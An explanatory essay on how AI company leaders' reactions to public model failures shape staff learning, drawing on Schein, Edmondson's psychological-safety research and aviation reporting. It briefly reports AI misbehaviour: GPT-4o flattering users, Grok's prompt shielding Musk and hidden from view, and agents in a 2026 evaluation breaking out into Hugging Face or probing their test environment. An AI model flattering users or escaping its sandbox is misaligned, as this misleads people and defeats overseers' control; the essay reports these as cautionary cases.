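# How AI company leaders respond to public model failures, and what their staff learn

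## Why would a leader's reaction to a failure teach staff anything?

When an AI model does something in public that people find offensive or dangerous, a senior person at the company usually has to explain it to customers, reporters and regulators. Employees hear the explanation too, and according to one influential theory of organisations, they learn more about their employer from moments like this than from its written values.

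Some explanations of a failure blame an employee, while others blame the company's own decisions. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that its instructions now told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone. He added that this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. In a post of May 2, 2025, the company wrote that some expert testers had sensed something slightly off before the launch, but that it had gone ahead because its other tests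 looked good, and that this was the wrong decision.

An engineer at xAI might have concluded that a well-meant mistake could end up on X along with a description of who made it, while one at OpenAI might have concluded that a vague worry about a model is worth pressing. These are guesses, as is much of what outsiders write about the lessons staff draw, so it matters what the underlying theory claims and how well it is supported.

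### What counts as a public model failure

A public model failure happens when an AI model's behaviour becomes known outside the company and people widely judge it wrong or harmful. This excludes bugs that engineers catch before launch, however bad, and odd answers that users share because they are funny. The model need not have malfunctioned in an engineer's sense; in February 2025, for example, the problem was what someone had told Grok to do.

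That instruction was in the system prompt, the standing text that a company gives a model before the user's first message. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes a later change to that prompt, which told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. GPT-4o's flattery came from post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text and which companies use to shape how the model behaves. Red-teaming means trying to break or misuse a model on purpose, to find its faults before outsiders do. Analytics India Magazine reports that Google DeepMind pairs it with "pre-mortems", in which staff assume that everything has gone wrong and then work out why.

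How easily a leader can blame one person for a fault depends on where it arose. One person can edit a system prompt, but many people usually work on a post-training run, so a leader who wants a single culprit for a fault in training will struggle to find one.

These are the main episodes:

| Date | Company | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Microsoft | Tay, a Twitter chatbot, posted racist and abusive messages |
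| November 2022 | Meta | Galactica, a model for scientific writing, produced fluent but false science |
| February 2023 | Microsoft | Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users and declared love to a journalist |
| February 2024 | Google | Gemini produced historically false images of people, including non-white Nazi-era soldiers |
| From October 2024 | Character.AI, OpenAI | Families sued, alleging that chatbots had contributed to users' suicides |
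| February 2025 | xAI | Grok ignored sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation |
| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 disappointed users, and its leaderboard score came from a version that Meta had not released |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | An update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users |
| May 2025 | xAI | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions |
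| July 2025 | xAI | Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models |

Llama 4 only loosely fits the definition of a public model failure, because critics objected to how Meta presented the model at least as much as to anything the model did.

### Schein's claim about critical incidents

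The theory comes from Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the MIT Sloan School of Management. In *Organizational Culture* (1990), he defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops while coping with its problems. The pattern has worked well enough for members to treat it as valid, and they teach it to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. On this definition, a group has to learn its culture from somebody or something.

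Schein gave leaders much of that role. An embedding mechanism, in his vocabulary, is a thing leaders do that teaches staff what the organisation values. By 2010 he counted six primary ones, which *Embedding Mechanisms*, a short supplement to a later study, sets out:

- what leaders regularly pay attention to, measure and control
- how they react to critical incidents and crises
- how they allocate resources
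- deliberate role modelling, teaching and coaching
- how they allocate rewards and status
- whom they recruit, select, promote and "excommunicate"

Schein's 1990 article listed only five primary mechanisms, leaving out the allocation of resources. Both versions of the list included reactions to crises. Schein also named six secondary mechanisms, including procedures, stories about important events, and formal statements of philosophy. These reinforce the culture only when they are consistent with the primary ones. In this scheme, a chief executive's conduct during a crisis is therefore a stronger influence on culture than the company's published safety principles.

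The 1990 article illustrates the process with a small group in which one member attacks the leader. Everyone sees it and is tense. Suppose the leader hits back, the others stay silent or approve, and the attacker apologises. Within moments, the group has begun to form a norm against attacking the leader. If this happens again, the norm can become a belief, and eventually an assumption that members no longer notice they hold. A leader who consistently responded to attacks differently would produce a different norm.

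Schein wrote in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010) that a group responds to a member's move by letting it stand in silence, approving it, discussing it or rejecting it, and that each response sets a precedent. One person's act becomes a group product because everybody witnessed both the act and the reaction. In a company, this would mean that a leader's statement teaches little by itself, because colleagues also watch whether anyone objects and what happens to the person who does.

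### Why a crisis would teach more than an ordinary day

Emotion is part of the reason staff learn from a leader's reaction. Schein thought that people hold shared assumptions firmly partly because those assumptions relieve the anxiety of not being able to understand or predict what is going on around them. A public failure causes a lot of that anxiety in a short time, and whoever first offers an explanation that makes sense relieves it. Schein added that groups are especially unwilling to reconsider lessons they learned from traumatic experiences. If he was right, staff could go on believing a poor explanation from a frightening week despite evidence against it.

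Another reason is that more staff see a leader's reaction to a public failure. A manager's response to a bug usually reaches only the few people in the conversation. Babuschkin posted his explanation on X, where every colleague could read it at the same time as the public, including anyone thinking of joining the company.

A crisis also tests a company's stated values. Schein called these espoused values, and *The Concept of Organizational Culture*, the opening chapter of his 2010 book, describes them as the principles a group publicly claims to pursue. Such principles are easy to hold while nothing competes with them. Musk had promoted Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", and then users found an instruction that shielded Musk from criticism. Babuschkin answered that xAI had reversed the change at once and that he was glad the company kept its prompts open to inspection. But The Decoder's *xAI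 alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) pointed out that the prompt told Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin explained as a guard against accidental disclosure. Employees were in a good position to compare the principle with the practice. Schein advised researchers studying a company to look for such mismatches.

### How good is the evidence for the claim?

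Schein's evidence is suggestive, but weaker than its fame suggests. He worked mainly from what he called clinical research, the observations a consultant makes while helping a client with a problem. This gave him access to executives that most researchers never get. In the 1990 article, he conceded that the method lacks the rigour of quantitative hypothesis testing and said the field was still looking for hypotheses. His account of norms forming around critical incidents came from training groups. The groups in his book had ten to fifteen members, and strangers who spend a few days in a room together are clearly different from a company with thousands of employees spread across offices and chat channels.

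One of Schein's own cases also shows that staff may learn only part of what a crisis could teach them. *The Concept of Organizational Culture* describes Alpha Power, an electric and gas utility criminally charged with failing to report asbestos after an accident. Its electrical workers had a strong norm against reporting spills and safety problems that would embarrass their group. Over several years, the company tried to replace it with a norm of reporting every hazard, even when that meant reporting a colleague or a boss. Reporting environmental events became routine, but some safety problems persisted wherever loyalty to the work group came into play. Despite pressure from a court and a clear mandate, the workers accepted only the part of the new norm that didn't require informing on each other.

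Schein's explanation is that organisations divide into subcultures with their own experiences as they grow, and leaders find that they can no longer change all of them. A safety team and a product team may well disagree about what the same apology meant. Reason (1997), a standard work on organisational accidents, notes a more fundamental disagreement among social scientists about whether culture is something an organisation has, which managers can change by introducing new measures, or something an organisation is, a property of the whole. Anyone who takes the second view should expect less from a single reaction by one leader.

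Schein's claim is a plausible hypothesis. Studies of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that members can admit errors without punishment, test a similar claim using better methods.

### Learning, blaming and minimising

Leaders' reactions to public model failures fall into three broad kinds.

A learning response identifies a cause of the failure inside the organisation and makes a specific change that addresses it. *Problems in dealing with problems*, a study of 54 British public inquiries published between 1990 and 2020, divides the correction of problems into detecting them, understanding what they mean and acting to prevent harm. A company can fail at any of these steps. It can also act without having understood the problem, and Reason criticises the habit of answering every accident with another procedure. The new rule may do nothing to prevent the next accident, though it lets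 everyone feel that somebody has acted. An announcement of "additional safeguards" is weak evidence of learning unless it is clear which weakness they fix.

A blaming response places the cause in a person or group, such as an employee, a team or the users. One can test for this by removing the culprit from the explanation. If what remains includes nothing the company itself should have done differently, the response is a blaming one. Reason observed that blaming the people closest to the work draws attention away from the organisation as a whole. The accused may still be at fault. Somebody did edit Grok's prompt, but blaming that person doesn't explain why one person could do so unchecked.

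A minimising response denies the failure, shrinks it or attacks those who reported it. One way to spot one is to ask whether the company would have anything to fix if everything the leader said were true. Benoit's (1997) catalogue of the ways organisations defend their reputations includes simple denial, presenting the act as not serious, and reducing the accuser's credibility. Some denials are accurate, so calling a response minimising doesn't imply that it was unjustified.

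Benoit counts shifting the blame as a form of denial, which makes sense when the audience is the public. For employees the two differ, because only shifting the blame accuses a colleague. *Generative organizational culture*, from the software research programme DORA, reproduces a related distinction by the sociologist Ron Westrum. Failure leads to scapegoating in power-oriented organisations, to "justice" in rule-oriented ones and to inquiry in performance-oriented ones. Westrum was classifying whole organisations, and a single reaction is often more mixed.

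Babuschkin's reaction was messy. He blamed a newcomer but said the newcomer had meant to help, which Benoit would file under good intentions, a way of evading responsibility. According to The Decoder, he also reportedly acknowledged that xAI's review process had missed the change before a larger update went live, which is the start of a learning response. Then he said "the system is working as it should", which comes close to minimising. Nolan reports that only days earlier, after Grok answered that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty, Babuschkin had called it a "really terrible and bad failure". A single label for the man or the company would hide most of these differences, so it is better to label the parts of a reaction separately and then ask which part the company acted on.

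### Public words, internal words, actions and conclusions

Accounts of these episodes often don't distinguish between what leaders told the public, what they told staff, what they then did, and what staff concluded.

Outsiders know the public statements about the February 2025 episode well. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* was still quoting the remark about the ex-OpenAI employee when Grok failed again that May. Outsiders also know of one action, the reversal of the prompt change. Babuschkin's posts don't show what xAI's managers said to the employee in private, which might have been kind or brutal, or what the other engineers thought of it.

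Researchers have mostly studied public statements, which are the easiest to collect. Prahl and Goh (2021) examined 23 AI failures, what the companies said afterwards and how the media covered it, and found that several established crisis-response strategies can work, judged by their effect on outsiders. A statement may calm reporters and still strike employees as false, because employees know what happened. Or lawyers may remove any admission from a public statement while managers hold a frank review inside the company.

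A chief executive's apology fits Schein's definition of an artifact, a visible product of a culture, which can be anything from a dress code to an annual report. He warned that outsiders find artifacts easy to observe but hard to interpret. He thought stories were especially risky to interpret, because nobody can tell what lesson a story carries without knowing the assumptions behind it.

If Schein's ranking is right, leaders' follow-through, meaning what they do afterwards, should count for more than what they say. He ranks promotions, budgets and dismissals as primary mechanisms, and formal statements of philosophy as secondary. When an apology and a promotion conflict, the theory predicts that staff will believe the promotion. Testing that prediction requires staff evidence, meaning direct evidence of what employees thought or did after the leader reacted, such as interviews, leaked messages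 or resignation letters. This evidence is much scarcer than press statements, and the people who supply it are seldom typical of their colleagues.

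## What does research on other organisations show?

Researchers have had better access to hospitals, factories and offices than to AI companies, and have asked people there whether it is safe to admit a mistake. People mostly say it is safer under leaders who take bad news well. It is harder to show that the leaders cause this difference, and none of the studies described here took place at an AI developer.

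### Hospital units with better managers reported more errors

The best-known result in this field, from Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), surprised her because she had expected hospital units with good leadership to make fewer drug errors. Her paper opens with a patient who was given a bag of lidocaine instead of heparin after a heart operation. An evening nurse noticed the error while checking the patient, who had arrived more than 24 hours earlier. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient since the prescription. Edmondson thought that failing to notice an error was as serious as making one, and she wanted to know whether some groups were better at noticing.

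She picked eight units at random from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists returned a survey about how their unit worked. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days.

Units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher error rates. Edmondson ranked the units on both measures and found a correlation of 0.74 between the rankings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Error rates had similar correlations with the quality of relationships in the unit (0.74) and with how well members thought the unit performed (0.76).

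Edmondson argued that units with good managers appeared to have more errors because a detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Her data give this some support. Errors that investigators knew of only because somebody had volunteered them correlated strongly with the manager's coaching (0.79), while errors that also turned up in the charts correlated with it weakly (0.31, not statistically significant). Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error had no relation to the unit measures she tested.

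She also sent a second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, to observe the units and rank them by openness. That ranking closely matched the ranking by errors, though one unit was clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial". According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the more open units often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff, while those in the punitive ones tended to wear business suits.

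The sample was only eight units, and the correlation was weaker (0.44) and could have been due to chance for the survey question directly about whether the unit held mistakes against people. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors they reported. Open units may make fewer errors as well as report more of them, but she called this speculation.

### Why a rising count can be good news

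Edmondson's explanation relies on the fact that the number of reported problems equals the number of actual problems multiplied by the share that people report.

Suppose engineers at an AI company find 60 worrying model behaviours in the spring and report 6 of them. Their manager then starts thanking people for reports and acting on them. In the autumn the engineers find 40 such behaviours and report 20. Reports have more than tripled, although the number of problems has fallen by a third. An executive who sees only the reports will think the model has got worse, and if he reprimands the team for it, reporting may well fall back to its spring level.

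20 reports could also come from 200 problems of which staff reported one in ten. A company can't tell from the count alone whether a team is careful or in serious trouble, so it needs a second measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak. Edmondson's investigators used charts for this. An AI company could plant ten known faults in its test results and count how many staff report. If they report five, they are probably reporting about half of the real problems too, and 20 genuine reports would suggest about 40 genuine problems. This assumes that people report planted faults as readily as real ones. They probably report planted faults more readily, because no one has to admit a mistake or embarrass a colleague.

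Another check is to look at outcomes that show up whether or not anyone admits a mistake. *The Correlation Between Neonatal Intensive Care Unit Safety* (2021) compared 2,073 caregivers' ratings of the climate in their units with records of how the babies fared. Units with higher teamwork ratings had fewer infections picked up in hospital (a correlation of 0.39), and so did units with higher safety climate ratings (0.29). These correlations are modest, and even the larger one means that teamwork ratings account for only about 15% of the variation in infections. Still, they make it less likely that openness only changes what people write down.

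### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

Three years after the hospital study, Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, gave the idea its usual name, psychological safety, and a way to measure it. Her definition covers any interpersonal risk, including asking for help, disagreeing with the boss and admitting an error. People avoid these risks because they can look incompetent, sometimes to the person who will decide on their next promotion.

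Edmondson tested the idea at an office furniture company of about 5,000 people. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, including sales, production, management and product development teams. They said how far they agreed with statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". They also rated their team's learning behaviour, or how much it sought feedback, shared information, discussed errors and experimented. Because people can rate themselves too favourably, she also asked 135 managers outside the teams, who received the teams' work, to rate them.

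Psychological safety had a correlation of 0.80 with learning behaviour as the teams reported it. That figure is very high partly because the same people answered both sets of questions, and a happy team will probably answer positively throughout. The correlations with outside managers' ratings, 0.60 for learning behaviour and 0.47 for performance, are a better guide.

Edmondson claimed that psychological safety improves a team's work indirectly, by leading people to discuss errors and ask questions. To test this, she put psychological safety and this learning behaviour into one regression, which estimates how much each predicts performance when the other stays fixed. Learning behaviour still predicted performance, but psychological safety no longer did, as one would expect if its effect ran through learning behaviour. However, the survey measured everything at about the same time, so it can't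 rule out that success came first and made people less afraid to talk about what went wrong.

Teams felt safer when their leader coached well (a correlation of 0.63) and when they had adequate resources, information and rewards (0.70). When Edmondson entered both factors into a regression across the 51 teams, this practical support clearly mattered, while coaching narrowly missed statistical significance. Coaching was significant when she analysed the 427 individuals. These results are consistent with Schein's theory, which counts budgets and rewards among the primary ways leaders teach staff what matters. They suggest that a leader who responds graciously to bad news but then denies people the time to investigate it will get less candour than he expects.

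Edmondson also went back to seven teams that had scored especially high or low on learning. Two of them didn't behave as their leaders' approach would suggest. A help desk was full of conflict even though its leader described efforts to coach it, and a product development team had energetic discussions and sought plenty of feedback even though its leader was passive and easy-going.

### People of lower status feel less safe

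The leaders in the furniture company weren't far above their teams in rank. Hospitals have a steeper hierarchy. In *Making it safe*, Nembhard and Edmondson (2006) studied what happens there when the person with a worry ranks below the person who needs to hear it. They surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units in the United States and Canada. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists.

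The size of the gap varied between units, and much of this variation was associated with what the two researchers called leader inclusiveness, meaning words and deeds by which a leader invites and shows appreciation for other people's contributions. They asked only the nurses and therapists to rate the doctors on this, because doctors may consider themselves inclusive when nobody else does. A unit that scored one point higher on inclusiveness scored about half a point higher on psychological safety, both on seven-point scales. Inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the differences in psychological safety between units. In units with inclusive doctors, the nurses and therapists felt nearly as safe as the doctors did.

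In units where people felt safe, staff were also keener on projects to improve care. The number of staff per bed, used as a measure of workload, didn't significantly predict that enthusiasm. These findings all come from one survey. Fewer than half of the people contacted replied, and the most intimidated may have been among those who didn't.

If the pattern holds at AI companies, the chief executive is one of the people least able to tell whether staff feel free to speak, having never had to raise a concern from a junior position in the company. A contract tester or a new hire would be better to ask.

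### Leaders who talked about their own faults

All the studies so far compare existing groups, so it's unclear from them whether open leaders make teams feel safe or whether confident, competent teams make it easy for their leaders to be open. To find out, researchers have to change how leaders behave and see what happens.

In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Coutifaris and Grant (2021) randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback, which is the usual advice, and others to tell their teams about criticism the leaders had already received. A year later, sharing criticism had raised teams' psychological safety, but asking for feedback had not.

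Interviews after another year suggested why sharing their own faults had worked better for leaders over time than asking for criticism. Asking had worked at first, but then leaders became defensive about the answers or did nothing with them, and employees noticed. Leaders who had told the whole team about their faults had made something like a public commitment to keep doing so. Employees responded with franker criticism, which gave these leaders something specific to fix. Brett Beasley writes in *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?* that many executives fear such openness will make them look weak, but Coutifaris and Grant found no sign that it damaged leaders' reputation for competence.

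*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2025) reports a second randomised trial that also found an effect. The researchers encouraged managers at a global healthcare company to hold regular one-to-one meetings with their staff. Psychological safety rose when managers were told to focus on what the employee needed. When they were told to focus on getting tasks done, the meetings helped only teams that already had a moderate level of safety. The measure was rather limited. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety* describes two questions from the company's regular staff survey, one of which asked whether people felt safe sharing feedback with colleagues.

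So leaders can probably change how safe people feel, at least in their own teams. The trials are the best evidence for this, but they tested what leaders did regularly in ordinary months. Neither tested anything like a single statement from a chief executive in the week after a scandal.

### Does blame spread?

Some experiments come closer to that situation because they showed people a public figure explaining a public failure. Nathanael Fast and Larissa Tiedens published four of them in 2010. In the first, described in Pacific Standard's *Blaming Others Is Contagious Behavior*, 100 people read about a special election that Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, had called to pass four propositions, all of which lost. Half read that he took sole responsibility, and the rest read that he blamed partisanship and interest groups. Everyone then described a failure of their own and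 explained its cause. Those who had read that the governor blamed others were twice as likely to blame someone else, according to Live Science's *Workplace Blame Is Contagious and Detrimental*.

In the last experiment, people read a story about the head of a foundation that had given grants to unsuitable organisations. Nearly 80% of those who read that he blamed others then blamed others for their own failures, compared with just under 40% of those who read that he took responsibility. But when people first wrote about a value important to them, which tends to make people less defensive, only 35% of those who read that he blamed others did so themselves.

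Fast and Tiedens concluded that watching someone dodge blame makes people want to protect their own image. They found no evidence that it changes people's mood or makes blaming seem acceptable. Participants still considered blaming inappropriate but did it anyway. Schein describes a different mechanism, in which a group learns a norm by seeing what its members tolerate. If Fast and Tiedens are right, engineers could disapprove of a leader naming a culprit and still become quicker to blame each other.

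These are big effects from small experiments, and the readers had no connection with the man in the story. Fast expected the effect to be stronger among people who saw someone shift blame in person, but the four experiments didn't test that. Nine years later, Lozano and Laurent (2019), in *The effect of admitting fault versus shifting blame on expectations for others*, knew of no other paper on how watching someone shift blame affects observers.

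In a related experiment, Lozano and Laurent gave 179 people a made-up article about a chief executive whose company had botched a website launch. Depending on the version, he blamed contractors, took the blame himself or said it was nobody's fault. Participants then read about a flood at a different company and predicted how its chief executive would respond. Lozano and Laurent thought that reading about an executive who blamed others would lead people to expect more blaming. Instead, people expected the most blaming after reading about the executive who took responsibility (5.14 on a seven-point scale, against 4.56 after the one who blamed contractors). Apparently, he surprised them so much that they treated him as an exception and fell back on the stereotype that executives blame others.

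This doesn't contradict Fast and Tiedens, who measured people's behaviour, not their expectations of strangers. But it suggests that one good apology may not persuade staff that the rest of management will behave the same way.

Participants rated how far each executive was trying to avoid blame and protect his image. The one who called the failure nobody's fault scored 5.27 out of 7, much closer to the one who blamed contractors (6.28) than to the one who took responsibility (2.62). Participants saw his minimising response as an attempt to avoid blame, though an executive may see such a response as a way to avoid accusing anyone.

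### Why organisations overlook small failures

In 2002, foam insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis during launch. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. The following year, foam broke off Columbia, and the shuttle was destroyed and its crew of seven died. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. The foam loss on Atlantis was a small failure, meaning an anomaly, near miss or minor error that does little harm but can reveal a larger weakness.

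AI development produces many such failures. A test may give an odd result that goes away on a second run. A tester may feel uneasy about a model without being able to say why, as some did about GPT-4o before its flattery became public. An agent may try something nobody asked it to do, such as probing the edge of its test environment. If the agent doesn't get out, the attempt is a near miss for the kind of break-in that Hugging Face suffered in July 2026.

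Companies can overlook these signs even when nobody intends to hide anything. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, studied how nurses dealt with daily breakdowns in their work. In one error they describe, staff prepared a patient for a colonoscopy, at some expense and discomfort, before the specialist found that she shouldn't have one. Nurses were inventive at getting round such difficulties, but they generally didn't tell anyone higher up. Patients got their care, but the hospital didn't learn from the problems. An engineer does much the same thing by adding a line to a system prompt to suppress a strange answer without reporting it.

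People who fear blame keep quiet about whatever failures they can, and small ones are the easiest to hide. Edmondson has asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserve blame, and they usually say 2% to 5%. When she asks how many are treated that way, they pause or laugh, then say 70% to 90%. In *Learning from failure in health care* (2004), she wrote that few health organisations learn systematically from small mistakes, and that leaders were critical to changing this.

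It can also be reasonable to ignore small failures, because most of them are insignificant. Language models give somewhat different answers between runs, so a single strange result may be noise, and a team that investigated every one would struggle to release anything. Edmondson noted that learning behaviour takes time and may yield nothing. Leaders therefore have to do more than encourage people to speak up. They must also give someone the time to sort the reports and the authority to delay a launch over one that looks serious.

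### Do organisations learn from large failures?

The best-known evidence that companies learn from big public failures comes from rockets. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) analysed more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later. By their estimate, an organisation retained 89% of what it had learned from a failure after a year, but only 34% of what it had learned from a success. They found that organisations learned little from near misses. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai complained that managers may fire people when they should treat the failure as a chance to learn.

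The statistics behind this finding have a serious problem. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, examined the method that Madsen and Desai and several other teams had used, which in its simplest form is this equation:

chance of failure now = a + b × (past successes) + c × (past failures) + random error

If c is negative, past failures seem to make another less likely, and researchers read this as learning. Bennett and Snyder tried the method on invented data in which nobody could learn anything, because every attempt had the same 1% chance of failing. In one run of 1,000 attempts, six failed, and the method gave a c of about −0.031. This implies that each past failure cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, although that chance was always 1%.

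We can see how this happens by grouping the attempts by how many failures came before them. The first group contains every attempt up to and including the first failure, the second runs from the next attempt through the second failure, and so on. Every group except possibly the last is a string of successes that ends in a failure. That failure comes when the count of past successes is at its highest for the group, so past successes seem to make failure more likely and b comes out positive. But the failure rate over the whole series isn't rising, so the equation has to offset this with a negative coefficient on past failures, which looks like learning.

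A second problem is that both counts keep growing and never return to an average, which makes the usual significance tests unreliable. Results that should appear by chance 5% of the time appeared in nearly half of the invented data sets.

Bennett and Snyder then measured how one outcome affects the next few attempts, a method that doesn't have these faults. They applied it to liver transplants and found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. In some versions of the analysis, a failed operation made another failure more likely.

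Bennett and Snyder didn't rerun Madsen and Desai's rocket data, and they point out that the extra controls in a real study may weaken the distortion they describe. Madsen and Desai could still be right. But the journal *Strategy Science* gave Bennett and Snyder its best paper award for 2026. In the Academy of Management's *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026* (2026), the judges call the qualitative studies more informative on this question than the large samples. Those studies mostly find that learning from failure is the exception, so it would be a mistake to assume that an AI company is safer because it has already had a scandal.

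### How far this applies to AI companies

The leaders in this research differ from the heads of AI companies because nearly all of them are nurse managers, team leaders or doctors in one unit, whom staff see every day. Even within the furniture company, teams differed a great deal in how safe they felt, and Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the differences between hospital units were "very much a local phenomenon". The nearest thing to evidence about chief executives is another of Coutifaris and Grant's studies. Board members rated top management teams as psychologically safer if the chief executive asked for feedback or shared it, but those teams are the executive's immediate colleagues. An engineer several levels down may take more notice of how her own manager reacted to a failure than of what the chief executive posted about it.

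Failures also differ in how obvious they are. Giving lidocaine to a patient who needs heparin is clearly an error, but colleagues can disagree about whether a chatbot is too agreeable or too willing to criticise a politician. The person who raises such a problem has to defend a judgement as well as deliver bad news. If anything, this should make psychological safety more important at an AI company than in a hospital, though I know of no measurement that would confirm it.

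Edmondson said that psychological safety doesn't mean permissiveness, but a team that did careless work could still score well on her questions if nobody got into trouble for it. People can also speak freely and be overruled, as OpenAI's testers were over GPT-4o.

Measuring employees' willingness to speak up would take little extra work. The healthcare trial used two questions from a survey the company was already running. An AI company that regularly surveys its staff could compare each team's answers from before and after a public failure to see whether that willingness had risen or fallen.

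## How do blameless postmortems work, and do they suit AI model failures?

A blameless postmortem is a written review of an incident that looks for causes in systems and decisions and doesn't punish people for honest errors. The procedure is meant to make staff willing to describe their own mistakes, as Edmondson found they were in the more open hospital units. Software companies took much of the idea from aviation, where a pilot who describes a near miss may also be admitting that he broke a rule.

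### Aviation incident reporting

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators learned that another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, but there was no way to tell pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

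The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began operating in April 1976. Anyone can send it a report, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. The reports go to NASA, which does not enforce the rules. NASA's analysts delete whatever could identify the people involved, publish the most useful reports and alert whoever can fix the hazard.

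The terms of the immunity are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports or use them to punish anyone. It also offers something to people whose violations it discovers by other means. It may still record the violation, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence
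- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years
- the person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name on it. NASA stamps the strip and mails it back without keeping a copy, so only the reporter has proof of who filed the report.

Reports of accidents and crimes don't get this protection. NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names included. So the scheme covers small failures, and a pilot who has crashed can't use it to avoid a penalty.

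NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 at first. As with Edmondson's drug errors, a rising count doesn't show that flying got safer, and NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented. British Airways has better figures. Reason writes that reports under its scheme more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while those rated severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. The airline also scanned flight recorders for unsafe events, a measure that didn't depend on anyone's honesty. If an event looked serious, a union representative discussed it with the crew and kept their names from management.

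### Who decides what was an honest error?

Reason thought a policy of never blaming anyone was neither feasible nor desirable. A few unsafe acts are reckless or amount to sabotage, and he expected workers to lose respect for a blanket amnesty. He argued for a just culture, which protects people who make honest mistakes but holds them accountable for recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing. British Airways put this into a standing order, under which it would consider discipline only if someone took a risk that "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training would have taken.

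A common way to apply this is the substitution test, which Vietnam Airlines includes in its guide for staff. Colleagues ask whether an equally motivated and qualified person could have made the same error in similar circumstances. If so, the person who made it is probably blameless.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, thinks this misidentifies the difficulty. In *Just culture*, Dekker (2008) argues that an act has no fixed amount of guilt, because people construct its culpability by how they describe it. He thinks the important question is who gets to decide which acts are culpable. *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* discusses a 2003 European directive that barred states from taking legal action against people who report incidents, except for gross negligence, but someone still has to decide which negligence is gross. At xAI in February 2025, Babuschkin made this kind of judgment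 himself when he posted on X that the employee who changed Grok's prompt had meant well but hadn't absorbed the culture.

### How software engineers adopted the idea

John Allspaw, later chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, popularized blameless postmortems among programmers with a 2012 essay. In the version reposted the following year, Etsy (2013), he explains that engineers who contributed to an accident give a detailed account, without fear of punishment, of what they did and when, what they saw, what they expected and what they assumed.

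Allspaw argued for this on practical grounds. An engineer who expects a reprimand leaves out details, so managers learn less about how people actually work, and the hidden weakness remains to cause someone else's mistake. He also assumed that the engineer's actions made sense to them at the time. The review should find out why, because the same reasoning will probably persuade the next person. He and his colleagues called this looking for the "second story", in which human error is an effect of weaknesses deeper in the organisation.

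Etsy's staff apparently took to the blameless approach. In *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, chief executive Chad Dickerson described employees emailing the company to confess a mistake and warn others against repeating it. This is a leader's account of his own company's culture, so it deserves some caution, but it at least describes something staff did.

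The fullest guide to the practice is Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. One of its stories illustrates Schein's point about rewards. An engineer released a change that took down a critical service, then reversed it within four minutes. Colleagues gave him two small bonuses for his quick reaction, and when he described the incident at Google's weekly company meeting in 2014, an audience of thousands, including the founders, applauded.

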